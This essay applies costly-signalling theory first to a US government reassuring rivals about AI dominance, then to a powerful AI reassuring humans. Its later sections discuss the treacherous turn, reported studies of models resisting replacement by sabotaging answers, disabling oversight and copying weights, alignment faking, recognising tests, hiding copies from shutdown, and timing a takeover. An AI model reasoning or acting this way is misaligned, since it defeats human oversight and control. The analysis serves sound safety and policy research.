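### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, consider a scenario in which the United States develops powerful AI well before its rivals and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could secure whatever outcomes it preferred and keep that position indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible. But rivals might fear that the United States would use it to threaten their survival, and might start a war to prevent this. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would hold back.

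Any signal would have to cost somebody something, and the political scientist Kai Quek distinguishes four ways in which a government can pay.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Making a pledge that voters or allies would punish it for breaking |
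| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment by keeping its promise | Placing assets with a third party |

Invented numbers can illustrate how Patell and Guest reach their results. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 10, and dominating the rival is worth 50 to a hostile American government and nothing to a benign one. To avoid the war, a benign government would pay a sunk cost of up to 10, while a hostile one would pay up to 60 because it would also gain the 50 from dominating the rival. The rival therefore learns nothing from any payment a benign government would make. Installment costs fail for the same reason, and a hostile government could pay them out of what it gains from domination.

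A hostile party that makes one of Kydd's concessions gives up a chance to exploit its rival, whereas simply spending money costs hostile and non-hostile parties the same. Patell and Guest leave these missed chances out of their model, so it doesn't show that every early concession would fail. But the tenfold example suggests that a chance missed today will matter little compared with dominance later.

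A pledge that ties a government's hands can restrain a hostile government as well as reveal a benign one. If the penalty for breaking it were at least 50, neither type would break it, and a benign government would never incur the penalty. The rival would not learn which type it faced, but it would not need to know, because both would keep the pledge.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not care about a broken promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by breaking it. Yoder adds that publics are often hawkish, and that in experiments leaders suffer less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or do not suffer at all. But Patell and Guest cite a recent survey experiment in which such penalties did help make assurances credible. Foreign governments can punish a broken promise only while they have something the United States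 still needs. The United States would presumably rather be admired than feared, but a rival would be rash to rely on that.

Patell and Guest suggest raising the penalty through American institutions, for example by requiring the president to consult Congress before using force. Such a requirement would need careful wording to cover AI-derived weapons. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected by the president to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Patell and Guest think no single measure of this kind would be enough, but several together might be. New rules about AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

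### Assets in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. With the numbers above, a deposit worth at least 50 would restrain a hostile US government even if nobody was outraged by an attack.

A hostile government could wait until it got the deposit back and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore look for something the United States could leave in escrow indefinitely and still use. Their best candidate is computing chips that the United States would operate remotely but keep in a country over which it has little control. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. Alternatively, the custodian could return the deposit a fixed time after American AI reached some agreed level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

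It is also hard to decide how large the deposit should be. A fortune by today's standards might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. If the value of dominance grew from 50 to 500, a deposit of 50 would no longer be a deterrent. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the American economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but the threat of losing artefacts would deter few would-be conquerors.

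Finally, a government able to overpower its rivals might be able to take its deposit back by force. The custodian could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the United States would have to strike the rival and the custodian at the same time.

Chips seem the most promising deposit because an attack could partly depend on them. If most American computing power were abroad, attacking would deprive Washington of some of the means to continue. This would work only until the United States built as much computing power again at home, so somebody would have to check that it had not. Patell and Guest themselves think Washington would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

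### Making exploitation impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would make it impossible or extremely difficult for the stronger party to exploit the weaker one later. The weaker party would then not need to know the stronger party's intentions or how much it stood to gain from exploitation. Patell and Guest consider two versions for AI. Developers could build systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them even when their operators ask.

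Either version would require technical control that developers do not have, because users can still get AI systems to do things their developers meant to prevent. The guarantee would also have to survive in each new generation, since a safe system might help build an unsafe successor. A system could perhaps refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee, but that would make mistakes in its goals harder to correct, and someone could use the same method to make bad goals permanent.

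Rivals would have to check that Washington had accurately described the AI systems they knew about and had no others. Proving that there are no hidden systems is much harder than letting inspectors count missiles. It might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the United States to rule out secret data centres, while American developers tried to protect their methods from inspectors.

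Even if all this worked, an AI system with no dangerous abilities of its own might contribute to research that led to new weapons. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this could also block much useful science.

The guarantee could apply to weapons instead. Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, such as a system that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up a large share of the arsenal, and it would have to be impossible for either side to fake an attack or hide one from them. A simpler limit would disable any weapon that entered a rival's territory, since the weapon would only need to detect its own location.

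Shields of this kind would also ease a problem that Yoder finds in most military concessions. A benign government that disarms to reassure one country may expose itself to another, so it hesitates, which makes it look hostile. It would have less reason to hesitate if it could give up the means of attack and keep its defences.

### Changing intentions and partial reassurance

Even a signal that correctly shows today's government is benign can fail to reassure, because a different government may hold the power later, or the same leaders may come to want more as dominance comes within reach. Gorbachev's concessions had the same limit.

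Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival would tolerate. Let p be the probability that a benign government turns hostile, c the rival's loss from fighting a preventive war, and V its loss if the stronger party dominated it. If the rival waits, its expected loss is p × V, so it will refrain from war only if p is at most c/V. If it would lose 10 from war and 200 from domination, p must be at most 5 per cent. If it would lose 1,000 from domination, the limit is 1 per cent. Few countries could honestly promise to keep the risk that low over several elections.

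This limit applies most directly to signals that reveal who is in charge. A penalty large enough to deter a hostile government would still work after a change of leader, unless the new leader valued dominance even more. A foreclosure guarantee would work regardless of who was in office.

Patell and Guest answer the pessimistic case by arguing that real rivals would be uncertain about much more than American intentions. They might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States will get one. Suppose a rival sees a 30 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would use it to destroy the rival. The combined probability is 6 per cent, just above the 5 per cent at which war becomes the better choice. If diplomacy and a few institutional measures reduced the chance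 that Washington would use the advantage this way to 40 per cent, the combined probability would fall to 4.8 per cent and the rival would do better to wait. Rivals may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case American restraint has to last only until they catch up.

This is a good reply as far as preventing war goes, but it depends on doubts that may not last. If the rival became certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the rival would refrain from war only if it put the chance of hostile use at 5 per cent or less. Measures that had reduced this chance from 50 to 40 per cent would then be far too little. Deciding not to fight also doesn't make a rival safe. It means only that the rival prefers a small chance of destruction to a certain war, and a country too weak to fight at all would have to live with a much larger chance of destruction.

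### Do small steps still help?

Osgood recommended small first steps to protect the initiator, but a dominant party needs little protection. Whether a series of steps helps the weaker side depends on what the stronger party could still do after the last one. Suppose the stronger party expects its later stakes to grow tenfold and makes ten concessions, each a tenth as large as today's main stakes. If it is hostile, the concessions together cost it 33 cents, the same as the single step considered earlier, and it still expects to gain $2.22. A hostile party would therefore gladly make all ten concessions, even though they look friendly to the weaker side.

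Starting small would also expose few hostile parties, unlike in the earlier three-round example, because a party that expects to become dominant has much less reason to grab a small prize early.

Gradual steps help if each one permanently removes part of what the stronger party could take. Suppose it could take 100 units from the weaker side, and each step halves that amount. After four steps it could take about 6. If the weaker side can survive that loss, it no longer has to guess the stronger party's intentions. If the steps were reversible, the weaker side could still lose 100. It could also lose 100 if the steps were permanent but the stronger party's power to exploit it doubled after each one. The stronger party must therefore give up power faster than it gains it.

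A party that is about to become dominant should reverse Osgood's order and make its largest and least reversible concessions early, while the weaker side can still inspect them and penalise cheating. Small steps would still be useful for practising inspections and learning what the weaker side finds convincing.

The weaker side can also test the other's intentions before it falls too far behind. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) shows that a declining state can do this by withdrawing from one region and watching what a rising state does there. A hostile state is more likely to show its aims once nobody is restraining it, so continued good behaviour is stronger evidence that its aims are benign. *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder's dissertation, gives Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere as one example. The danger is that the rising state proves hostile after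 the declining state has given up a region to it.

Another possibility is limited containment. Yoder (2019) finds in *Hedging for Better Bets* that this reduces a rising state's incentive to send dishonest signals. A state gains less by pretending to be friendly if it will meet some opposition however well it behaves.

Schram and Yoder reach a related conclusion in *Putting Yourself Out There* about a rising power whose intentions are private. They argue that adversaries can find it easier to give credible assurances when each can do the other moderate harm. A much stronger party that wanted its rival to believe its assurances might therefore leave the rival some means of hurting it, such as a nuclear force that could survive an attack, or custody of the chips in an escrow arrangement. The stronger party would then take the same kind of risk as Osgood's initiator, and the weaker side's response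 would matter to it.

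## Could a stronger AI reassure humans this way?

In the examples so far, the stronger party has been a government. An AI system with goals of its own could one day be stronger than humanity, and if it meant no harm, it would face an extreme form of Osgood's problem. It could safely make almost any concession, but people would have good reason to doubt every one. A benign AI, in the sense used so far, would only have to prefer living alongside people to taking what they have, even if it didn't share human values.

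No existing AI system is powerful enough to be in this position. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, sort AI systems by power and call present ones low-power, because people can reliably control them whatever their goals are. That may overstate how reliable the control is, but no present system could win a conflict with humanity. High-power systems could overpower everyone if they chose to. A wide band of roughly human-level systems falls in between, able to do great damage but might still lose. Most of the theory is about this middle band. Salib is a law professor, and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher, not the political scientist who counted friendly and hostile acts.

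### Why a bargain might fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80. Each can expect 40 units from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40. Goldstein then identifies three obstacles that could stop them from agreeing on such a split, all of which seem worse between AI and humans than between states.

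One obstacle is disagreement about who would win. If each side puts its own chance at 70 per cent, each expects 56 units from war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. States can judge their chances by studying each other's past wars and counting each other's tanks, but nobody has fought a war against an AI, and a benchmark score does not translate into a chance of victory. Biological weapons may be useless against software, and people can't easily predict how an AI will pursue a goal, because it learns its methods in training rather than following a designer's plan. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so to see no need to bargain.

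A conciliatory AI would have to reveal what it can do as well as what it wants. This could backfire. Proof that humans would certainly lose a conflict might make them settle, but it would also show them how much they had to fear.

The second obstacle is that AI systems keep improving. Suppose the two sides have 100 units to divide this year and 100 next year, and a war would destroy a fifth of the units not yet divided. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance next year. If people fight now, they can expect 90 per cent of the 160 surviving units, or 144. If they wait, the AI could let them have all 100 units this year. But next year it could expect 64 units from fighting and would accept no less, so people would get at most 36. Their total would be 136, which is less than they could expect from fighting now, so the AI could not prevent a war even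 by giving up everything this year. A promise of 45 units next year would be enough if people could hold the AI to it.

Some bargains also shift power themselves. In Goldstein's example, an AI that lets people keep an off-switch becomes weaker, and is then less able to object when they ask for more. Conversely, if people let an AI improve its own abilities, even within limits, it becomes somewhat stronger in the next negotiation. He thinks compromise over such things is unusually difficult.

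Goldstein's third obstacle is that humans and an AI may have no obvious shared limits on fighting. Human enemies have often kept a war small without a formal agreement because both could see the same obvious stopping place, which Schelling called a focal point. Examples include a coastline or the line between gas and ordinary explosives. With the payoffs in Goldstein's example, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so, and a focal point provides that confidence. But an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein argues that tit for tat fails for the same reason, because each side needs an act that matches what the other did.

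This objection applies less to Osgood's plan than to tit for tat, since he never required a matching response. But each side must still recognise the other's act as a concession. If an AI deletes one of a thousand copies of itself, people may not know whether it has made a sacrifice or removed a copy it didn't need.

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human power. He says models of conflict do not apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from a conflict as the gap in power grows. If he is right, the theory is most useful before an AI becomes much stronger than humanity, and is of little help in predicting what would happen afterwards.

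### The treacherous turn

Even within that period, good behaviour may prove little. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn". A hostile AI that understood its situation would cooperate while it was weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or change its goals, and would turn on them only once they could no longer stop it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie similarly describe systems that seem to share their developers' aims during training but reveal different priorities once they are deployed and capable enough.

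In the terms of Kydd's model, benign and hostile AIs pool, meaning that both make every early concession. The concessions therefore do not change anyone's estimate of which kind of AI they are dealing with. The party discussed earlier, whose later stakes grew a hundredfold, was in much the same situation.

Experiments already give some reason to worry. Salib and Goldstein describe two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4, two families of AI model, that systems with different goals would replace them. Models responded by slipping subtle mistakes into their answers, trying to disable oversight and copying what appeared to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. In a third study, Anthropic, which develops Claude, deliberately produced a misaligned version, one with goals its developers did not want. This version reasoned that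 it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators also reported that leading models could often tell when they were being tested, and that some behaved better when they could.

Tests provide less evidence when a hostile AI can recognise them. Suppose 100 of 300 possible AI systems are benign, and a hostile one misbehaves only when it mistakes a test for a real opportunity. If it makes that mistake in one test in 100, a series of 100 tests will expose about 127 of the 200 hostile systems, and a system that passes them all has a 58 per cent chance of being benign. If it makes the mistake once in 10,000 tests, the same series will expose only about two, and a system that passes has barely more than the original one-third chance of being benign. Making tests harder to recognise therefore helps far more than adding a few hundred that are easy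 to recognise.

Some critics of Bostrom's argument reply that a hostile AI would have to become skilled at deception before it first gave itself away, and that clumsy early versions would expose the problem. The experiments partly support them, since researchers did catch the models. But researchers can count only the deceptions they notice. If developers train those away, the remaining systems may be honest or just better at hiding.

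The philosopher John Danaher objected in 2015 that the treacherous turn argument makes suspicion of an AI impossible to refute, because if good behaviour is just what a deceiver would show, no amount of it can reassure anyone. This would be a serious fault in a claim that all evidence is worthless. Kydd's model supports only the narrower claim that good behaviour counts to the extent that a hostile AI would have lost something by it, so someone who accepts the treacherous turn can still say what would change their mind.

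Waiting is also risky for the AI. Suppose a hostile system has a 10 per cent chance of taking over now and would have a 90 per cent chance in five years, but its developers are 20 per cent likely to replace it each year. Waiting gives it about a 30 per cent chance of success, so it waits. If the yearly risk of replacement is 50 per cent, waiting succeeds less than 3 per cent of the time, and the system does better to act at once. Rapid replacement might thus lead some hostile systems to reveal themselves while people could probably still defeat them, but a 10 per cent chance of losing everything is a terrible risk to take for that information. The reason to act early also disappears if the AI expects its replacement to share its goals.

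### Exposing its reasoning and giving up computing power

A strong AI that wanted to prove it was benign could let people read its reasoning. This is attractive in theory because it would mainly hurt deceivers. A hostile AI whose every plan was visible would lose any chance of surprise, while a benign one would lose little more than some privacy and perhaps its bargaining position. Domestic reforms had a similar advantage as concessions by governments.

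People would have to know that they were reading the AI's real reasoning. If the AI just wrote out its thoughts, a hostile one could write agreeable thoughts without giving anything up. Grey and Segerie define deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs, so an inspector has to be able to read those representations. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, among the ways advanced AIs might verify each other's commitments. Humans checking a stronger AI would be worse placed than another AI, because the AI they were inspecting might understand the tools better than they did, or might have designed them.

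One copy of the AI could also think in full view while another made plans elsewhere, and a successor might reason in ways that could not be interpreted with the old tools. Exposure would therefore have to cover every copy and each new generation. Exposure could start a conflict as well as prevent one. A benign AI with unusual goals might honestly show people that it would like to use half the world's electricity for something they considered pointless.

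An AI could instead give up computing power, by handing over some of its chips or letting people switch them off. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check an AI's intentions, and an AI can't quickly build a factory to replace lost chips. But a small concession would prove little, because a hostile AI would willingly give up a few data centres to gain trust. If the concession were so large that the AI could no longer overpower anyone, a hostile AI would lose its chance to take control, while a benign one would lose only the work it could have done with the chips.

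Verification then depends on whether the AI has chips that nobody knows about. Patell and Guest ran into the same problem with governments, and an AI that could rent computers under false names would make it worse. Better software would also make the sacrifice smaller over time. If an AI gives up nine tenths of its chips but doubles what it can do with each remaining chip every year, it will be back where it started in a little over three years. Limits on computing power would therefore have to tighten as software improved, or come with limits on the AI's freedom to improve itself.

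### Accepting shutdown and leaving humans independent

Accepting shutdown might mean letting people turn the system off for a while and then restart it. A hostile AI that expected the restart would lose almost nothing, so the test would show little more than that the switch worked that day. Leaving a working switch permanently in human hands would be a much greater sacrifice, because it would expose the AI's whole future to human error or malice. A benign AI with projects it cared about might also refuse. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system can't achieve its goals, whatever they are, if someone turns it off, so both kinds of AI have a reason to resist.

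If people really held such a switch, the AI would lose the advantage over them that matters most here. The relationship would be closer to the one Osgood had in mind, in which each side can badly hurt the other. This makes the switch the most valuable of the four concessions for humans and the hardest for an AI of either type to make.

The switch works only if no copies of the AI exist outside its reach. Suppose again that 100 of 300 possible AIs are benign and would all accept a switch. Of the 200 hostile ones, 100 have hidden a copy somewhere and also accept, while the others refuse. An AI that accepts is then benign with probability one half. If a search would find nine in ten hidden copies, only ten hostile AIs would pass it, and an AI that accepts and passes would be benign with probability 91 per cent. The search therefore provides much more reassurance than the acceptance itself. But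 searches become harder as AIs improve, and a successor built without a switch would make the old agreement pointless.

The last candidate is to leave people with infrastructure that the AI does not run, such as farms, power stations, water supplies, factories and means of defence. By doing this, a hostile AI would give up some resources and the power to starve people into obedience, but not much else if it could seize everything later. The concession is therefore a rather weak signal of intentions. Its main value is that people are better off with the infrastructure even if the AI turns out to be hostile.

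In the earlier example of Patell and Guest's limit on tolerable risk, a rival that would lose 1,000 units from domination could tolerate only a 1 per cent chance of it. If independent food, power and defences reduced that loss to 100 units, the rival could tolerate a 10 per cent chance. A frightened human government would then have less reason to strike first, which would also help a benign AI.

Engineers could check much of this themselves by cutting the connections to the AI and seeing whether the lights stayed on. But the equipment could have hidden faults if the AI designed it or wrote its software, and it would be of little use to people who had forgotten how to run it. A power station would also still exist when a new version of the AI appeared, while a promise might not survive the change. But the new version could take the station unless people could defend it. None of the four concessions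 would amount to what the last section called a foreclosure guarantee if the AI stayed strong enough to reverse it by force.

### What humans could give back

People could offer a few things in response to an AI's concessions, but most of these offers would lose value as the AI grew stronger.

| What humans could offer | What it would be worth to a much stronger AI |
|---|---|
| Continued operation, without shutdown, retraining or replacement | A great deal while people can still do these things, and nothing afterwards |
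| Resources such as chips, electricity and land | Something, if taking them by force would destroy part of them |
| Legal standing to own property, make contracts and sue | Something, while people still run the courts and markets it uses |
| Honest information about their plans and fears | Something, until it can find out for itself |
| An end to resistance | As much as the resistance could cost it |

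Of the things humans could offer a stronger AI, an end to resistance would probably stay valuable the longest. Even people with no hope of winning could sabotage power lines or chip factories. Salib and Goldstein mention in passing that humans might prolong their bargaining power with a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources an AI valued if it took over. This would give the AI a reason to leave people alone, much as a weaker state's surviving nuclear force gives a stronger state a reason for restraint. But the people in control of this doomsday device might misread an accident, and a benign AI would face the same threat as a hostile one.

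Other AIs might give a strong AI more reason to keep its word than humans do. If several strong systems had to deal with each other, they might be less willing to trust one that had broken its word to people. DiGiovanni's model has only two AIs and leaves out such reputational incentives, so it does not show how strong they would be. The other systems might also conclude nothing from how one of them treated a much weaker species, just as few trading partners judge a farmer by how he treats his chickens.

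An AI might also value human goodwill for its own sake. It would then care about reciprocation however powerful it was, but such a system would already be benign. The difficult case is an AI that is indifferent to people and would keep a bargain only as long as it benefited from doing so.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law pushes such an AI and its owners into a prisoner's dilemma, because the AI is property that a company may delete or reprogram at will. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be deleted or reprogrammed.

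In the paper's model, a right not to be shut down works as a concession only within a narrow range. The right moves some value from people to an AI that submits to working for them. The AI submits only if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back. People exploit it only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, and if they did leave it alone, it would do best to attack. With 5,000 to divide, the transfer must be between 1,000 and 2,000. If the prize for a successful attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, although the situation would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The more generous the right is, the more value people give up, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it once they could.

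Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue when harmed. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. The two sides could repeat such trades. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack.

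This resembles the gradual investment in Schelling's problem of Alice and Bob, with courts to discourage cheating. Unlike in GRIT, the two sides agree on each exchange beforehand. But the grant of rights could itself be a unilateral concession, and Salib and Goldstein suggest it might be a costly signal that people intend to cooperate.

The argument is weaker than the arithmetic suggests because Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting. They say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is still better. Frequent trade or growing gains could overcome this, but an AI that discounts the future heavily might never find peace worthwhile.

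War also remains possible when trade is worth more, because each side may attack out of fear that the other will. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to trade too. If it is worth 20,000, a chance above one in sixteen is enough. So the gains from trade have to be large, at least between parties that mistrust each other.

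The gains depend on people having something to sell, which Salib and Goldstein think they might even if AI became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for research. But Salib and Goldstein admit the argument fails if people use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. Suppose a repair would take chip time worth 10 units to the AI, so it would pay a human up to 10 units to do it. If the land and energy that keep the human alive are worth 12 units to the AI, it gains more by taking them than by hiring the human.

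A more basic problem is that once an AI is stronger than the state, a court can't make it keep its side of a contract, even if the court can still order people to pay it. Salib and Goldstein recognise that neither party can credibly promise not to capture the institutions that enforce promises. Legal rights therefore seem most useful for AI systems in the middle band, because those systems still have something to lose by breaking the law.

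AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, also discusses whether companies could profitably make AIs with rights. A company would have less reason to build an AI if it had to let the AI keep its own earnings. Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights that people take for granted. They think rights to self-improvement, unrestricted copying and broad privacy would make AI systems more dangerous by changing the balance of power too fast or hiding it.

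### Concessions from humans to AI systems

People are still the stronger side, and some have begun to make concessions or propose them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they expressed about future models, though it did not commit to acting on those preferences. One of its reasons was that Claude models had misbehaved in some tests when they faced replacement.

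The promise resembles one of Osgood's first steps because it is public, small and unilateral, and Anthropic asked for nothing specific in return. Storage costs little, so a company with no concern for its models could make the same promise for its image. Storing a model also doesn't keep it running. But a hostile AI that expected people might revive it one day would have less reason to gamble on an early attack. By the same reasoning, it would have less reason to reveal itself while it was weak.

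An AI would find it very hard to check whether people had kept such a promise. Its developers control nearly everything it reads, and they routinely test models in invented situations. A model that has learned to suspect tests has good reason to suspect offers too. Some researchers have therefore suggested that developers adopt a special marker for statements to AI systems and never attach it to a false one. The marker would need years of consistent use to become credible, and a single test that broke the rule could destroy that credibility.

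Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris argued in 2025 for making outright deals with misaligned AI systems while they are still too weak to take over. A system might work honestly or reveal its misalignment in exchange for a later payment. DiGiovanni's list of things AIs might bargain over includes compensation for their labour and for promises not to sabotage alignment work. Rewarding confessions could attract false ones, so people would have to pay for evidence and not for the claim alone.

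Goldstein suggests larger concessions, including citizenship in existing states or a territory such as Antarctica. A territory would give both sides a visible border to respect, and data centres there would give the AI something to lose. But it would also give the AI a secure base from which to grow stronger, and people could not easily take the territory back.

Timing matters as much for these offers as for an AI's own concessions. Suppose taking over would be worth 100 units to an AI and failing would leave it with nothing. With a 5 per cent chance of success, it should prefer any guaranteed amount above 5 units. If it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, they must promise more than 10. Once its chance of success has risen to 60 per cent, a guaranteed amount would have to exceed 60 units, and a promise with a 50 per cent chance of being kept would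 have to exceed 120, which is more than there is to give.
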